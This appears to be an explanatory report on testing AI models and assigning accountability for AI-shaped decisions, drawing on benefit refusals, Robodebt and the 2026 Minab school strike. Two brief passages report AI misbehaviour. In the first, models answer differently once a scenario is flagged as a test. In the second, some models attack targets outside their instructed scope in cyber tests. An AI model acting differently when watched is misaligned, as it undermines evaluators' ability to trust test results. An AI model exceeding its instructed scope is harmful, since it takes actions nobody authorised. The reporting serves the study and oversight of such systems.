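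The average score for willingness to fight fell from 20.72 to 7.29, with declines for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the largest drop, from 26.83 to 0.06. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but the number of civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This change occurred mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight given to civilians.

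The added sentence could work like any other instruction, by suggesting what kind of answer the user wants, so the result does not show that the models were trying to deceive anyone. But a tester who mentions the purpose of a test may measure behaviour that disappears in ordinary use. Real tests usually give subtler clues than the added sentence, and the experiment did not measure their effect. A defence ministry could run the same cases with and without signs of a test and compare the answers.

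#### What simulations can show about deployment

A simulation can show that a model is capable of a bad decision, that one model makes it more often than another in the same conditions, or that a deadline changes its choices. It can't show how often a model will make bad decisions in deployment, because that depends on the situations that arise, the information the model receives, the actions it is allowed to take and the people who can stop it. A headquarters might never give a model the option to bomb a hospital, but it might give it a report that wrongly labels a hospital as a barracks, which none of these simulations tested.

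The war-game format may also make players more likely to escalate. Drinkall cites the researcher Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted war games produce more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the harm to people. If so, the format caused part of the escalation measured in the simulations, and human players might escalate for the same reason.

Failures in a simulation are therefore more informative than clean results. One order to attack a refugee camp proves that a model can produce such an order. After 30 runs without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, and that estimate applies only to the simulated war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. That is a good reason not to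 deploy a model just because it passed a simulation, but armed forces can still use simulations to reject models that fail.

A headquarters would learn more by testing its intended planning tool on past operations with known outcomes. The tool would receive the original reports, including the wrong ones, and officers would respond to its target lists as they would on duty. Testers could then count how often the tool proposed a protected site and how often it left out the best target.

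### Measuring autonomy in use

Measuring exercised autonomy requires records of the system in use. The benefits agency's reply tool must hold any draft containing a refusal or a sum of money for an official. Suppose that in one day it holds 50 drafts and sends 450 replies, and a check of all 450 finds 9 that stated a sum of money and should have been held.

The tool held only 50 of the 59 replies that should have gone to an official, so it missed 15 per cent of the cases in which it had to stop. Although 98 per cent of the automatic replies were within the rules, the 15 per cent figure better measures whether the tool stays within its permission, because the 98 per cent figure would rise if more claimants asked harmless questions.

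Anthropic published a study of exercised autonomy in February 2026, using records from its coding agent, Claude Code, and from agents that customers run on its models. In Claude Code, the longest stretches of work without human input grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

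Those figures describe how people used the product, which no laboratory test could have shown. But how long an agent works is a poor guide to the consequences, since it can search files harmlessly for 45 minutes or wrongly refuse a benefits claim in a second. Anthropic was also studying its own product. Programmers can usually undo a bad change to their code, and a benefits agency can't assume that its officials would interrupt an agent as readily as programmers do. Anthropic can't see the prompts on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the department would have to measure its own use there.

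Evaluators need to measure whether an agent stays within scope separately from whether it completes its task, because a capable agent may complete the task by doing things nobody authorised. In simulated cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute has found that some models attack targets outside the scope of their instructions.

An agency can start measuring before it allows its tool to send anything. For 20 working days, it could record what the tool would have sent while officials answered the mail. At 50 a day, about 1,000 messages would need an official's approval over that period. If the tool held all 1,000, the upper bound on its rate of missed stops would be 0.3 per cent, or about three a month. The messages would be real, in their real proportions, and would not mention a test.

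After launch, the size of the daily sample determines how soon the agency notices a problem. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong replies to 5 per cent. An official who checks 10 replies a day has a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong that day (0.95¹⁰), while one who checks 100 has a chance of less than 1 per cent. The agency could check 100 a day for the first few weeks after every update and fewer once the results are stable. It should also decide in advance how many wrong replies it will accept before it restricts the tool to drafting again, since that decision will be harder once officials rely on the tool.

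## Who answers for a decision that a model shaped

Some mistakes will still harm people even when an agency tests a model well and samples its work. Who must answer for them depends on the kind of accountability. Legal liability means paying compensation or otherwise making good a loss. Under command responsibility, a military superior answers for crimes that subordinates commit. An official has a duty to give reasons to the person a decision affects. Political accountability requires ministers and department heads to explain themselves to elected representatives and eventually to voters. Each kind requires different proof, so someone can escape one and still face another.

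### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns its behaviour, there may be nobody who can fairly answer for what it does. Andreas Matthias called this "the responsibility gap" in a 2004 article, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Combined, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it.
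2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't foresee or control everything it does.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, neither its makers nor its users are responsible.
4. The machine isn't responsible either. Sparrow's reason is that punishing it would make no sense, because it can't suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Sparrow adds that fighting a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning while in use. Most language models don't, because their weights stay fixed until the supplier releases a new version. But nobody can list their outputs in advance, so the second premise still describes them fairly well.

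The usual reply is that people who authorise a system remain responsible for authorising it. Suppose an agency head approves a model for 50,000 claims after tests that can't rule out a 1 per cent failure rate. The agency head can't foresee which claims will go wrong but can foresee that about 500 might, and is free to accept that risk, limit the model's use or reject the model. The third step is therefore mistaken in treating a lack of control over each result as enough to show a lack of any responsibility.

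Sparrow anticipated this reply. Commanders already answer for shells that miss, but he thought it unfair to hold them responsible for an autonomous weapon in the same way, because their orders no longer determine whom it attacks. His objection is strong for a lieutenant who must use a weapon without seeing its test results, but much weaker for the people who bought the weapon, read the results and set its limits.

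Whoever authorises a system is responsible for taking a risk, which is different from being responsible for a particular refusal. If the tests were thorough and the model makes fewer mistakes than officials do, an agency may wrongly refuse a claimant even though no one acted badly, and it would still owe her the money.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, was more concerned that blame would fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the institution behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, but not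 whether the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, but the operators believed it was shut, and many accounts of the accident stressed their errors.

The official who signs 294 refusals at 90 seconds each is in a similar position. The letters name the official but not the manager who set the pace. Elish's argument draws on a few well-known accidents, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. It also doesn't excuse an operator who had time to check and dismissed a warning, because that operator did have control.

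### Proving liability

A person who sues for compensation usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused a loss. In the disability case, experienced officers would have granted 44 of the 294 refused claims. On these figures alone, a refused claimant has about a 15 per cent chance of being one of the 44. Civil courts generally require proof that something is more likely than not, so she would need evidence that the model mishandled her own file. The agency or its supplier holds most of this evidence.

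A revised EU directive on product liability makes it easier to sue a software supplier over products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. But the directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, not a lost benefit payment by itself.

Victims of a military strike may be unable to have their claims heard in court. US law allows many negligence claims against the federal government but excludes claims that arise from wartime combat and claims that arise in a foreign country. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' relatives sued both the government and the companies that built the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), so no trial established how far the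 crew or the equipment was at fault. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims without accepting legal liability.

### Reasons, labels and appeals

Someone whose claim is refused often needs an explanation more than damages. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, and that the decision-maker should state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. To challenge those reasons, the claimant has to show that they are inadequate or were not the real basis for the decision.

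The real basis for a decision is hard to establish when a model has drafted the letter explaining it. A refusal letter might state that, on the medical evidence, the claimant can walk 200 metres, without disclosing that the model's summary left out a consultant's letter saying otherwise or that the official read only the summary.

How an agency classifies a decision may determine whether the person affected finds out that a model shaped it. If the agency records a refusal as solely automated, British law requires it to tell her and allows her to contest the result. In the EU, she could also ask how the system reached its answer. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that providing a formula is not enough.

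If the agency records the official as the decision-maker, these safeguards may not apply. The claimant receives the official's reasons, though the decision may really have rested on the model's output. She could argue that the official's involvement was not meaningful, but she would need the agency's logs to prove it. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem, because its right to an explanation covers decisions people make based on a high-risk system's output. That right depends on the high-risk rules, whose main duties for benefits systems don't begin until December 2027.

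A benefit claimant can normally appeal, whichever label the agency uses. In Britain, the department first reconsiders the claim, and then an independent tribunal can decide it afresh. An American disability claimant can usually ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then a further review inside the agency. The last step is a federal court, which mostly considers whether substantial evidence supports the decision.

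A fresh hearing is the best remedy for a model's mistake, because the tribunal only has to decide whether the claimant qualifies, not work out why the model proposed a refusal. It needs the consultant's letter to do that, so the agency should send the original file instead of the model's summary. If the agency uses the same model to prepare its internal reconsideration, the reconsideration may miss the letter again.

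An appeal can correct a decision only for the person who makes it. If 11 of the 44 claimants appealed and 9 won, 35 would still be without benefits they were owed. Each tribunal would also see only one case, and could easily take the error for an isolated slip.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a faulty system can keep running even after people successfully appeal against its decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A program took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits.

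Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. The program spread their yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, assigning them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when they earned nothing. The agency asked people to explain differences between these averages and the income they had reported, sometimes with payslips from years before, and raised a debt if they didn't.

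This case had no responsibility gap, because anyone could work out what the formula would do. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard the appeals, ruled in five cases that averages alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish first-stage decisions, so most people with similar debts never learned of them. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

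The government and its officials answered for it in different ways over several years. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, found that Scott Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled. He had taken the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister. He rejected the finding. Voters had already removed his government in 2022. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current or former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

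A faulty language model would be harder to challenge than Robodebt. The scheme repeated one mistake in every case, so lawyers could challenge it once on everyone's behalf. A model might omit a letter from one file and misread a date in another, so claimants might have no common flaw to challenge. They would need evidence of the model's overall error rate, which only the agency may be able to measure.

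### Command responsibility

Articles 86 and 87 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions set out the duties of military superiors. To hold a commander responsible for a subordinate's war crime, a prosecutor generally has to show that the subordinate committed the crime and was under the commander's effective control. The prosecutor must also show that the commander knew, or had information that should have revealed, that the crime was happening or about to happen, and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish it.

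To convict a commander over a subordinate's war crime, the prosecutor still has to find a human subordinate who committed one, because a model cannot. There may be no such person if the analysts and lawyers honestly relied on a wrong label from the model. The case then depends on whether the commander met their own duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

The commander's knowledge is harder to prove as well. A contributor to The Cove writes that Australian commanders are responsible for recommendations "they neither built nor reviewed". In the article's hypothetical scene, an officer receives a target with a confidence score of 0.94. If the scores are accurate, about 60 of every 1,000 targets with that score will be wrong, and a commander who knows this has been warned. If nobody has checked the scores against real outcomes, the officer doesn't know the size of the risk. Armed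 forces that never measure a model's errors could therefore make their commanders harder to convict, unless courts treat the failure to measure as a fault in itself.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

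A preliminary US military inquiry found that the United States was responsible for a strike on a school in Iran, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. Officers at Central Command, which was running the war, had set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the building as military. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Investigators looked into whether AI was to blame, and officials said in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

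Later accounts gave AI a larger role. Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery contributed to the attack, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials, some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

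These officials were describing what people expected of the software, not claiming that it chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence in the wrong label stayed high throughout. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command's civilian-harm team, cut from ten people to one, did not review the site.

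CNN's sources, as cited by The New Arab, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, but that staff ignored the alerts for "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with the account that staff relied on Maven to warn them. Both accounts could be true if the alerts came from other software, or if staff dismissed routine alerts and assumed that a serious problem would trigger a different alert.

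It is not publicly known whether a language model had any part in the strike. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. No published finding indicates that it did so for this school. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. The group accused him of shifting the blame to an unnamed "human" who makes the final decision, which is close to what Elish describes.

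The legal findings so far don't depend on AI. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that US forces had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The report is not binding, and the US government rejects it, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A prosecutor would still need to prove what a given commander knew. If CNN's sources are right, a log showing who dismissed the alerts could matter more than any model output.

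### Waiting for the Minab report

Holding leaders politically accountable doesn't require proof of a crime, but Congress and voters need to know what happened. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Central Command received the independent investigation's findings in April. An official told CNN that the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to KEYT.

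That explanation is plausible for a chain of databases, software and reviewers, which also gives officials a reason to keep investigating. According to The Straits Times, by October the report had been nearly complete for several months, and aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. It had not been made public by early December 2026.

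The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so under that wording it could delay handing over the report by not declaring it complete. A fixed date would prevent that.

### Two Pentagon standards of accountability

The accountability clause in NSPM-11, the White House memorandum, covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not mention targeting errors, such as striking the wrong building. Commanders still answer for those under the law of war and military law, but the memorandum gives no guidance on how they should treat a model's output. It also creates no right enforceable in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on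 AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the previous administration's policy came with a framework of minimum risk practices and that NSPM-11 has no equivalent.

A Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers "fully accountable" for the code's security, functionality and integrity, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. For proprietary software, approved AI services must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use, MeriTalk reports.

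| | NSPM-11 | Software instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Who is accountable? | Commanders, directors and agency heads | Developers and their teams, without absolving the government |
| For what? | Civil liberties, privacy, and avoiding censorship and bias | The security, functionality and integrity of code |
| How should they treat AI output? | Not specified | As unverified until reviewed and tested |
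| What must they record? | Not specified in the clause | Models, versions and significant datasets |

The public text of these two documents provides for clearer scrutiny of a model's change to a line of code than of its summary of an intelligence report, although classified rules may fill some of the gap. The Pentagon could extend the "unverified input" rule to summaries about targets, so that an officer would have to check the original reports before relying on a summary. That would not have been enough at Minab, where the false label came from a military database, so the rule would also have to cover old records written by people.

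The software instruction could also produce the problem that Elish describes. If managers expect a developer to approve thousands of lines of AI-generated code a day, calling the developer "fully accountable" may only determine whom they blame. The statement that using AI does not absolve the government offers some protection if investigators also look at who set the workload.

### What a record needs

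The institution has to save six things when the decision is made, because an inquiry can't reconstruct the decision later by asking the model to explain its answer or by running it again. The new answer may differ from the old one.

| Item | What it helps an inquiry establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, with its instructions and settings | Whether the agency had tested the system it was using |
| Input | Whether the consultant's letter, or the date of a satellite image, reached the model |
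| Output | What the reviewer saw, word for word |
| Evidence viewed | Whether the reviewer opened the original documents or only the summary |
| Time spent | Whether a proper review was possible |
| Changes made | What the reviewer altered, added or rejected, and why |

The Pentagon's software instruction explicitly covers much of the first row. A contributor to The Cove proposes a broader record for strikes that would name the model and include its confidence score, the checks people made and a flag for doubtful training data. Both leave out how long the reviewer spent and which documents they opened, so neither would show whether the reviewer did more than sign.

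Time spent is easy to misread, because a file that stayed open for 40 minutes may have had an official's attention for only two. A file open for only 90 seconds, however, can't have had a thorough review. The record of evidence viewed helps because it shows whether the official ever opened the consultant's letter.

The record should also include any alerts, who dismissed them, and the order or target that set the pace of review. Without that order or target, investigators will find the official who signed but may miss the manager who allowed 90 seconds for each review. An agency should keep civil records at least until the deadline for appeals has passed, and give claimants their own records on request. Military records may have to stay secret for longer. An office outside the unit that carried out the strike should hold a copy, so that the people under investigation don't control the evidence.
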